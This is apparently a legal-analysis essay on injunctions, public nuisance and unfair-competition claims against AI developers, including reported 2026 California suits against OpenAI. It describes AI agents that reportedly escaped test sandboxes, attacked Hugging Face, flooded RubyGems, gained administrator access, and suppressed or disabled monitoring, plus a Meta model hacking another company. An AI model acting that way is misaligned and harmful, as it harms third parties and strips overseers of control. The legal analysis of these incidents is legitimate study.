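When the harm is smaller and easier to price, a court may let the defendant pay damages instead of stopping the activity. Atlantic Cement's plant near Albany, New York, shook its neighbours' land and covered it with dust. The trial court put the permanent damage to their properties at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. Under the old New York rule, the neighbours would still have won an injunction, because even $100 of damage a year was enough.

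In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), a majority of the state's highest court abandoned that rule in an opinion by Judge Bergan. The court granted an injunction but told the trial court to lift it once the company had paid permanent damages. The majority considered giving the company 18 months to solve the dust problem instead, but doubted that one firm could do so in that time when the whole cement industry had not. Judge Jasen, dissenting, said the court was in effect "licensing a continuing wrong" and that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. He would have set the 18-month deadline.

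The neighbours in *Boomer* had already suffered the harm, so the case does not help a court decide how probable a future harm must be to justify an injunction. It could still help a developer facing a few private plaintiffs. Judge Bergan weighed the plant against the losses of the people who had sued, and left the wider effects of air pollution on health to public agencies. If a judge did the same with an AI product, a harm spread over millions of people would hardly count, and the developer could avoid an injunction by paying damages to the few who had sued. This would not work where the plaintiffs fear mass death, since no payment to them could make up for it.

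### When an agency skips a review

Plaintiffs have also challenged new technologies in court without proving that they are dangerous. In the whale case, the National Environmental Policy Act required an environmental impact statement. If an agency approves a project without a proper study, a court can hold the approval unlawful even if the project turns out to be harmless.

*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (D.C. Cir. 1985) concerned a plan for one of the first deliberate releases of genetically engineered organisms. University of California scientists wanted to spray potatoes with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage, and the National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment. Judge J. Skelly Wright upheld an injunction against it under the National Environmental Policy Act because the agency had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread. He did not find that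 the bacteria were dangerous. He also lifted a wider order that had stopped the agency from approving any other release, since the plaintiffs had not shown that each one would go unreviewed. The scientists ran the experiment in 1987, after further reviews. The injunction delayed it by about three years and led to a better study of the risks, which is roughly the Act's purpose.

The Supreme Court made injunctions against future harm harder to get in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). The Department of Agriculture had allowed farmers to plant alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller, without writing a full environmental impact statement. Growers of conventional alfalfa feared that the new plants would cross-pollinate with theirs. A trial judge cancelled the approval and banned nearly all new planting until the department finished the study. The Supreme Court threw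 out the ban by seven votes to one, holding that the growers had to satisfy the four-factor test even though the study was missing. They could not show that they needed the ban, because planting was already unlawful once the approval was cancelled, and the department might later allow only limited planting far from their fields. Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that the engineered gene had already spread to other alfalfa. The department finished its study in December 2010 and approved unrestricted planting the next month.

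The growers did have standing, because they faced a substantial risk of cross-pollination and had to pay for testing to guard against it. The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* had far more trouble. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, acting without lawyers, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator built by the European laboratory CERN under the French-Swiss border. They feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. They argued that the United States should have prepared an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the collider.

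According to Johnson, Judge Gillmor described a genuine disagreement among scientists, but she held that American involvement was too slight to bring the project under the statute and that the political process should settle the matter. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The court found their fear speculative and reasoned that an American study would not have given the United States control over CERN.

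People who want to stop a private AI company mostly can't use this route. The statute binds federal agencies, so no federal study is required when a developer trains a model with its own money on its own computers. That could change if Congress required a licence for training and the licensing agency skipped or rushed its study. Even then, the plaintiffs would probably win only a pause while the agency completed the study.

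### Judging a catastrophe when every expert has a stake

No court has decided whether the collider was safe. Johnson wanted to show how a court could have. A judge would have about ten days to prepare for a preliminary injunction hearing on physics that even other physicists find hard to follow. Expert witnesses would help less than usual, because those who defended the collider might fear for their careers and those who opposed it might fear for their lives. The usual tests for expert evidence also fail. A judge would normally ask whether an expert's theory can be tested, but testing it would mean running the collider. General acceptance among physicists would not settle much either, since the plaintiffs' complaint was that physicists as a group had misjudged the risk.

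Johnson proposes that the judge leave the physics aside and ask how far to trust the people and arguments behind the assurance of safety. There are four questions:

1. How settled is the theory? In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes, and in 2001 theorists showed that this one might. CERN then relied on the prediction that black holes would evaporate, but dropped that argument after a leading theorist questioned it in 2004. Its 2008 argument depended partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars.
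2. How likely is an ordinary mistake? The physicist Adrian Kent found errors in both of the main safety papers for an earlier accelerator on Long Island. The authors of one had calculated that the chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error".
3. Could honest people have fooled themselves? CERN had committed nearly all its research to the collider, and particle physicists are a close community that tends to dismiss outsiders.
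4. Do the assessors gain from a particular answer? Every author of the two main papers on the black hole risk had a tie to CERN.

There is a good mathematical reason for asking these questions. Johnson takes it from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who pointed out that an expert's estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability of a disaster is

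P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose physicists estimate a risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' estimate. Almost all the risk therefore comes from the chance that they have made a mistake.

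But the answer depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000, and none of Johnson's questions helps a judge estimate it. A bad argument that a bridge is safe is not evidence that the bridge is dangerous. Johnson would still let a judge grant an injunction based on any one of the four questions, which seems far too generous. Most large engineering projects involve a close-knit team with money at stake and some new theory, so a judge doing so could stop nearly all of them.

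Johnson also examines CERN's critics much less closely than CERN itself. One of the critics' main papers had failed to get into a journal, and Johnson answers that publishing it online exposed it to the same scrutiny. That may be right, but critics can also become too attached to their own theories, so a fair test would apply all four questions to them too.

The approach works better as a way to decide how much weight an assurance deserves. Judges do this all the time, as the Illinois court did when it discounted permits based on SCA's data. *Reserve Mining* also suggests that Johnson is too pessimistic about experts, since the court there appointed its own and relied heavily on him. If a defendant does badly on the four questions, the natural remedy is to order an independent assessment before the machine starts. Kent and another physicist, Francesco Calogero, both wanted people with no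 stake in an experiment to assess its risks, and Calogero suggested adding a "red team" to argue that it was dangerous. Such an order would delay the defendant somewhat, but it would not require the judge to settle the science.

Johnson's method may suit AI better than it suits physics. Plaintiffs could use discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents, to learn whether a developer's staff had raised concerns and how managers responded. They could also call former researchers as witnesses. These researchers may know the company's systems well and no longer depend on it for a salary, although some will own shares in it or hold grudges against it.

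### How small a probability is too small?

Once a judge has some estimate of the risk, the Leubsdorf-Posner formula gives a way to use it. The plaintiff's harm, *Hp*, becomes *p* × *L*, where *L* is the loss from the disaster and *p* is the probability that it will happen before trial if the judge refuses the injunction. The judge should grant the injunction if

*P* × *p* × *L* > (1 − *P*) × *Hd*

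*P* is still the plaintiff's chance of winning, and *Hd* is still the harm to the defendant. Suppose *P* is 30%, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the delay caused by the injunction would cost the developer $1 billion.

| Probability of disaster (*p*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Cost of wrongly refusing (*P* × *p* × *L*) | Cost of wrongly granting ((1 − *P*) × *Hd*) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
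| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $3 billion | $700 million | Grant |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $300 million | $700 million | Refuse |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $30 million | $700 million | Refuse |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $3 million | $700 million | Refuse |

The result changes at a risk of about 1 in 4,300. For a new technology, honest experts could easily disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and in this example the case would depend on which estimate the court accepted.

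The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Posner once valued human extinction at $600 trillion, using $50,000 per life. Johnson objects that economists usually value a life at about $5 million, which makes the loss $30 quadrillion for six billion people, even without counting future generations. At that figure, a one-in-a-million risk has an expected loss of $30 billion, and the judge should grant the injunction after all. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, so a plaintiff could stop any activity by describing a conceivable way for it to cause extinction.

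Johnson shows how sensitive such calculations are to their assumptions by redoing Posner's for the Long Island accelerator. Posner had found a net loss of $100 million. Using slightly different guesses about the value of research and of a life, Johnson found a net gain of $1.1 billion and concluded that cost-benefit analysis is little help in such cases. That goes a bit far, because even though the formula can't produce a reliable answer from unreliable numbers, it does show which numbers the parties disagree about.

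It also explains why a skipped review is so useful to a plaintiff. If an agency has plainly broken the law, *P* might be 90%, and the risk of disaster in the example needs to be only about 1 in 90,000. When the claim is that the technology itself is dangerous, *P* depends on *p*. Under the Illinois rule, a plaintiff who proves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster has not shown that harm is highly probable, and so will lose at trial. *P* is then close to zero, and a large *L* does not make up for that unless it is infinite. To help the victims of unlikely catastrophes, a court would have to change the underlying rule, as Justice Ryan wanted, or a legislature would have to pass a statute like the one in *Reserve Mining*.

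Finally, *p* should include only the risk that the order would remove. If a competitor would train an equally dangerous model a month later, halting one company's training run prevents much less than the full expected loss. Developers will make this argument, but it is weaker when the danger comes from one company's poor security or a fault specific to its model.

### What persuaded the judges

The plaintiffs who won by proving danger could all point to something physical already happening. Laboratories had measured fibres in the water and air around Reserve's plant, and doctors knew that similar fibres caused cancer in workers. The Kentucky mine was already removing the pillars. Wagner and Sancho had only a theory, and even a judge who took it seriously did not stop the machine. For AI, the nearest equivalent to measured exposure is probably a test in which a particular model does something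 dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or escaping from the computer system meant to contain it.

The case for an injunction in Wilsonville rested mostly on past incidents and the defendant's own evidence. SCA's delivery records showed that drums had arrived leaking, its site manager testified that the containers would not last forever, and one of its experts thought the soil was even more permeable than the tests suggested. This made it hard for SCA to dismiss the danger as imaginary. People suing AI developers can also cite past incidents, including the unauthorised intrusions of 2026, but they will have to show that these make a much larger disaster likely.

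Plaintiffs also have admissions from AI companies, but most are unlike SCA's records of leaking drums. Amodei's 25% estimate is about the future of AI in general, and a judge cannot tell from it whether next month's model is dangerous or whether stopping one company would help. An internal report that a specific model had evaded its safeguards, followed by a manager's email approving its release anyway, would be much closer to SCA's records.

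## Public nuisance and unfair competition: the California suits of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco Superior Court to stop five AI developers from building more capable models. Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the same court for orders against OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July. Both suits rely on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general also alleges a public nuisance, a much older claim that can lead to larger orders.

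### What counts as a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that injures health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, and so interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. The nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. A public nuisance claim suits harm spread across many people, because the plaintiff does not have to identify each victim or add up their losses.

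In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, the California Supreme Court said that an interference must be both substantial and unreasonable to be a public nuisance. It is substantial if an ordinary person would find it seriously annoying or intolerable, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. In a suit against an AI developer, the court would weigh the value of the conduct in dispute, not the medical research and economic growth that the developer would naturally cite. Using a badly secured environment to test a model that can hack is worth much less than AI as a whole.

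The plaintiff must also show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the nuisance. The defendant does not have to own or control the place where the harm occurs if it created or helped create the nuisance. When the complaint is about how a company promoted a product, California courts also require proof that the company knew of the danger.

The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can sue over a public nuisance on behalf of everyone affected. A private plaintiff must show a special injury, which the hacked company could probably do but a campaign group would struggle to do.

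A court can order abatement even after the defendant has stopped, as long as the hazard remains, and it often has the defendant pay into a fund that an outside administrator runs. The fund pays only to remove a continuing hazard and does not compensate people for past harm, so it differs from damages even though the two can look similar. Because abatement is an equitable remedy, no jury decides the amount. Delay in suing is less of a problem than in most equity cases, since the Civil Code provides that no lapse of time can make a public nuisance lawful.

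### Lead paint and opioids

California's largest abatement case took 19 years. Santa Clara County sued several makers of lead paint in 2000, and nine other cities and counties later joined it. Lead paint in old houses breaks down into dust and flakes that can damage young children's brains. Most of the paint had been on the walls for more than half a century, and nobody could tell which company had made the paint in a particular house.

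In January 2014, after a trial without a jury, the judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes for lead paint and making them safe. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld most of the reasoning but reduced the award. It accepted that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it could poison children. The companies argued that a danger inside private houses could not violate a public right. The court answered that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, so the public has a right to housing that does not poison children.

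But the court found no adequate evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950. It limited the fund to homes built before 1951, and the trial court recalculated the cost at about $409 million. In July 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, about 27% of the original award.

Oklahoma's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. The state had sued Johnson & Johnson for promoting opioid painkillers with misleading claims about addiction. In 2019 a trial judge ordered the company to pay $572 million, which he cut to $465 million after finding an arithmetical mistake. The money was for one year of treatment, training and other public programmes. The state had asked for about $17 billion to cover a much longer period.

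The Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the judgment by five votes to one in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*. It said that making and selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer has no control over a product after selling it, and that liability could continue indefinitely. Johnson & Johnson's drugs made up only about 3% of the state's opioid prescriptions, and the company had stopped promoting them years earlier. The court wanted to limit public nuisance to discrete, local problems and leave wider policy to legislators. Oklahoma's statute covers conduct that "endangers" health or safety, which sounds broader than California's wording, so the two results differ mainly because the judges saw their role differently.

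*ConAgra*, unlike the Oklahoma decision, binds trial judges in San Francisco, but California plaintiffs can still lose on causation. In November 2021, a judge in Orange County, California, ruled against three counties and the city of Oakland in their opioid case, holding that they had not shown that misleading marketing led doctors to write medically inappropriate prescriptions.

The case against OpenAI avoids much of what defeated Oklahoma's case. The attorney general is suing over agents that were running in OpenAI's own tests, on models it had not released, rather than over what customers did with a product after OpenAI sold it. OpenAI therefore had more control over the agents than a drug company has over pills it has sold. The case looks more like the one over the Wilsonville landfill, where the operator's chemicals threatened to leave its land.

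By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's June 2026 nuisance claim against OpenAI is closer to the opioid cases because it concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children who become addicted to it. A court that followed Oklahoma's reasoning could reject Florida's claim and still accept California's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests experimental models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from the outside world. In July 2026, agents running on some of these models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 hostile actions between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The company estimated that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days. California alleges that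 around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them then took part in the attack.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. In an August report, it said that the agents had been looking for answers to their test tasks instead of keeping to their assigned roles, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and monitoring.

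The state alleges that there were earlier warnings. In May and June, according to its complaint, OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. If the state can prove that these agents were OpenAI's and that the company could have known this at the time, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the events of July were unexpected.

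The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that a swarm of agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. It says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count may not show how serious the incidents were, because opening one forbidden web page and breaking into a hospital might each count as one loss of control. The state also says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents.

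Other developers had similar problems. On 6 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had gone onto the internet by itself and hacked another company, and Anthropic had also described models that went beyond their instructions, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline.

### What California wants from OpenAI

The attorney general makes two main accusations. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring that it did not provide. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state says OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for. The second accusation, which is the basis of the nuisance claim, is that the testing itself endangers the public.

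The deception claim is probably easier to prove. A public prosecutor suing under the UCL has to show only that a statement was likely to mislead people, not that anyone relied on it or lost money. The court could compare what OpenAI published with what its engineers did, without estimating the probability of a future disaster.

But winning on deception might not change how OpenAI tests its models, because the company could remedy a false promise by withdrawing it. The state could answer that the UCL lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, and that a company with OpenAI's record should have to keep its promise. Still, because the wrong in a nuisance claim is the danger itself, that claim gives a judge a firmer basis for ordering better containment.

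The state asks for an injunction, abatement, disgorgement and civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the disgorgement request covers any profits from the business practices that Bonta calls risky. Those profits may be hard to find, because the models that escaped were experimental and OpenAI was not selling them. The state would have to link the careless testing to money from later products, perhaps by showing that such testing brought those products to market sooner.

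The penalties are up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and there are two named defendants, OpenAI Group PBC (the operating company) and the OpenAI Foundation. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation:

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum against both defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss-of-control events | 80 | $400,000 |
| Hostile actions against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
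| People who read a misleading assurance (hypothetical) | 10 million | $50 billion |

A penalty near the last figure is unlikely, because the judge can set one far below the maximum and the Constitution bans excessive fines. But courts sometimes count each communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, after the trial judge counted the misleading materials individually. OpenAI's public statements could therefore cost it much more than the attack.

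It is less clear what is left to abate, because the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, whereas old paint stays on the wall until somebody removes it. A California court does not grant an injunction merely to punish past conduct, so the state must show that the danger continues. It relies on the other incidents and on OpenAI's later disclosures. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

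OpenAI will say it has fixed the problem, or is at least fixing it faster than a court could. It paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. This would be a good answer if the evidence showed the incidents had stopped. A pause of less than two weeks does not show that, and the October disclosure suggests serious gaps remained at least until then.

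OpenAI may also argue that no public right is at stake, since Hugging Face is a private company with private servers. The state anticipates this argument in its complaint, where it says that future incidents could affect anything that depends on a computer or an internet connection. A judge who followed *ConAgra* could treat the internet as an essential community resource like housing. That would be new, but it seems a fairly small step, given that hospitals, banks and water companies all rely on the internet.

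Pusateri's main public reply was that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This claim has some support beyond Meta's and Anthropic's disclosures. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or try to restrain those models with written instructions.

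The reply is a weak legal defence. In the 1880s, many companies in the Sierra Nevada were washing away hillsides with water cannon to find gold, and their debris filled rivers and flooded farms downstream. California's attorney general sued one of them, and in *People v. Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company* (1884) the state's Supreme Court upheld an injunction against it, although its neighbours were doing the same thing and the industry had done it openly for decades. The court said that judges may restrain contributors to a nuisance either together or individually.

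Industry practice could still affect whether OpenAI acted unreasonably. If no developer knows how to contain its strongest models, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But that would not help OpenAI much, since it would also suggest that no developer should run such tests without further precautions.

The suit may produce information before the court issues any order. The state served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI answered its demands with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. In a lawsuit, the state can question OpenAI's engineers under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents. If the judge agrees, at least the state's lawyers may see the full list of incidents.

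### What the nonprofits want from five developers

The nonprofits' case, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, is much more ambitious. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the date of the suit. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

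The nonprofits claim that unlawful practices include recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A practice is "unlawful" under California's Unfair Competition Law if it violates some other law. California has no law against building general AI, so the plaintiffs have to show that building it violates a broader rule or is "unfair".

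California judges disagree about what "unfair" means when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh the harm to the public against the usefulness of the practice. Others require a link to a policy the Legislature has already written into law. The nonprofits have a reasonable case under the balancing approach if they can prove the risk. Under the stricter approach, they would need to find a law whose policy the companies' work threatens. Laws against hacking would meet that requirement for the agents' attacks, but they would give much weaker support for a ban on all stronger models.

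The plaintiffs cite both incidents and warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also quotes Elon Musk on AI's potential for "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper's statement that general AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could permanently destroy humanity. These quotations make it awkward for the companies to call the plaintiffs' fears absurd. But Altman's remark is more than a decade old, and none of the quotations identifies a dangerous model, which is also the weakness of Amodei's 25% estimate.

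Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI systems have evaded safety controls credible and the claims about existential threats speculative. A judge would probably take roughly the same view. The incidents support an order about containing and monitoring agents. To justify stopping all progress in capability, the plaintiffs also have to prove that no lesser order would be enough. They argue that none would be, because the companies do not understand how their systems work and cannot reliably control them. This is a serious argument that experts could support with testimony, but it makes the whole case depend on the hardest scientific question in the field.

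| | *People v. OpenAI* | *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff | The state, which does not have to show a loss | Four nonprofits, which must each show lost money or property to rely on their own standing |
| Defendants | Two OpenAI entities | Seven entities in five developer groups |
| Claims | UCL and public nuisance | UCL |
| What the plaintiff must mainly prove | OpenAI misled the public, or its testing creates a continuing danger | Building more capable AI is itself unlawful or unfair |
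| Main evidence | OpenAI's incidents, promises and disclosures | Incidents at several companies, and executives' and scientists' warnings |
| Orders sought | Injunction, abatement, disgorgement and penalties | A limit on capability and a ban on autonomous AI research |

The day after the nonprofits sued, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the earliest deadline would fall in mid-December. The companies will probably begin with a demurrer, a motion arguing that a case must fail even if every fact in the complaint is true. The nonprofits could lose at that stage without a judge hearing any evidence about AI risk. OpenAI is less likely to defeat the state's entire case this way, because a false promise about safeguards is an ordinary kind of UCL claim.

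### Have the nonprofits lost money?

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice.

Campaign groups do not usually lose property to the companies they criticise, but *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gives them another way to qualify to sue for unfair competition. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The Association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding, partly by advising doctors and preparing guidance. The California Supreme Court held unanimously that this could count as lost money, because the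 Association had paid for staff time it would otherwise have used for other work. To count, the work must respond to a practice that threatens the group's mission, and it can't be preparation for the lawsuit.

This is almost the opposite of the federal rule on campaign groups' spending, which is probably why the nonprofits sued in state court under a state statute.

Each organization still needs evidence of what it spent and why. Heat Initiative might show that it moved staff from its other child-safety work to deal with a particular company's model. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder case to make, because it ordinarily responds to dangerous AI and the companies will say it diverted nothing. It could reply that it had to drop one AI project to work on another after the July attack. The spending must also relate to the practice that the plaintiffs want to stop. Hours spent responding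 to an escaped agent support a claim about containment, but do little to support one about a model that has not been built.

The four nonprofits suing have a fair chance of establishing standing, because California courts can usually let a case proceed if one plaintiff qualifies. However, they would need to show a loss caused by each of the five companies, and a group that spent all its time on OpenAI might have no claim against Meta.

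### Is this a question for a judge?

California courts can decline to grant relief under the UCL even if the plaintiff has standing. They may abstain when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy, do the work of a regulatory agency, or supervise an order that would be very burdensome to enforce.

In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an insurer had paid a middleman a fixed sum per patient to arrange care, and the middleman went bankrupt owing money to a hospital. The hospital's owner argued that the arrangement was unfair because the insurer had shifted too much risk onto the middleman. The Court of Appeal declined to intervene because it would have had to decide how health care finance ought to work. The nonprofits' request would require a policy decision at least as large. A limit on capability would affect national security, medicine and much investment,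 and no statute sets out how a judge should weigh these against the risk.

The nonprofits can cite *Arce v. Kaiser* (2010), where a health plan had refused to pay for certain autism therapies. The trial judge abstained, but the Court of Appeal reversed because the case depended on what a contract and a statute required. Judges routinely decide such questions, even in complicated industries. The nonprofits could also argue that abstention makes sense only when someone else can act, and that no agency has the power to order what they want.

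California's Legislature has acted, which weakens that argument. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The companies will say that legislators considered the danger and chose disclosure over a ban. The state's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that the Legislature has permitted. But it also said that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it, and the Act does not obviously permit developers to build a dangerous model by requiring them to report on it. The nonprofits therefore have a decent answer to the claim that the Act protects the companies, but a weaker one to a judge who thinks the Legislature should decide.

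This is much less of a problem for the attorney general. He can ask the judge to hold OpenAI to its own published policies, which looks more like *Arce*. But a broader injunction would look more like regulation, and a detailed set of rules for testing frontier models might face the same objection. Federal preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, could also limit both cases.

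### Free speech

OpenAI could argue that its statements about safety were contributions to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects even when they are mistaken. Nike made this argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after a Californian sued it under the UCL over press releases and letters to newspapers and universities that allegedly made false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court ruled four to three that these were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to an audience that included its customers. A state may forbid misleading commercial speech. This reasoning fits OpenAI's descriptions of its sandboxes quite well, but it would not fit its predictions about the future of AI.

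The companies can also argue that restricting the models themselves restricts speech. Programmers express ideas in code, so a court order forbidding someone to write a program looks like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American judges almost never allow. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech. It nevertheless upheld an injunction against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than the ideas it expressed. Such an order must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

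An order to contain and monitor agents should easily survive a free-speech challenge, because breaking into a server is not speech and OpenAI could still publish whatever it liked. The limit on capability that the nonprofits seek is much more vulnerable. It would stop a company from building a model that wrote better poetry or explained physics more clearly, even if the model was no better at hacking. The plaintiffs could reply that developers can't separate these abilities, since training that improves one tends to improve the others. If they can prove that, a limit on overall capability may be the narrowest order that works. Otherwise they would do better to ask for limits on specific dangerous abilities.

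### Developers outside the case

An order from a San Francisco court would bind the defendants but not their rivals, including developers in China that no California court can reach. The companies will say that the order the nonprofits want would therefore let less careful competitors take the lead, without making the world safer.

That objection is weak against the attorney general's case, which is mostly about one company's poor security. As in *Gold Run*, stopping one source reduces the harm by that source's share, whatever the others do.

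The nonprofits, however, are worried about a race, in which the danger comes from whoever first builds a system that nobody can control. Halting the leaders might only mean that someone else builds one a little later. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one of the defendants causes a disaster in the next five years, and that halting them would raise the chance of a rival causing one from 1% to 2%. The order would then lower the total risk from about 3% to about 2%, half the reduction the plaintiffs would claim.

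That might still be well worth doing, and rivals could slow down too if they depend on copying what the leaders publish. But these are guesses about how companies and governments abroad would react, and judges are poorly placed to make them. The nonprofits could reduce the problem by asking for an order that lasts a year, or until the companies meet a stated safety test, so the court could see what rivals did before deciding whether to extend it.

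## Disgorgement of profits: the securities cases and their limits

California wants the profits OpenAI made from the practices described in its complaint, along with penalties and restitution, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most American law on disgorgement comes from securities cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments, has used the remedy for more than fifty years, and the Supreme Court has ruled on it three times since 2017. The latest ruling, from June 2026, makes the remedy easier to use when harm is spread over many people. But a court can take only net profit, and a developer that spends more than it earns may not have any.

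### How the Supreme Court shaped the remedy

When Congress created the SEC in the 1930s, it gave the agency no power to take a wrongdoer's profits. Lower courts gave it that power in the 1970s, according to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The SEC gradually expanded the power, often collecting more than the defendant had gained and sending much of the money to the Treasury instead of to investors.

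Charles Kokesh, who ran two investment advisory firms, took $34.9 million from the funds they managed. The trial judge ordered him to give up all of it, including $29.9 million taken more than five years before the SEC sued (the law firm Akin Gump's *Kokesh v. SEC*). Federal law sets a five-year limit on suits for a "civil fine, penalty, or forfeiture". In *Kokesh v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this limit applied to disgorgement. It reasoned that disgorgement was a penalty because courts ordered it for breaking a public law, and did so to deter people rather than to compensate anyone.

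That put the remedy in doubt, because courts of equity traditionally refused to impose penalties. The Court addressed this in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and Xin Wang, a married couple in California, had raised nearly $27 million from Chinese investors to build a cancer treatment centre and spent most of it on marketing and salaries. The trial judge ordered them to disgorge nearly everything they had raised. By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court held that the SEC could obtain disgorgement, but only if the amount did not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and was "awarded for victims", according to SCOTUSblog's *Liu v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

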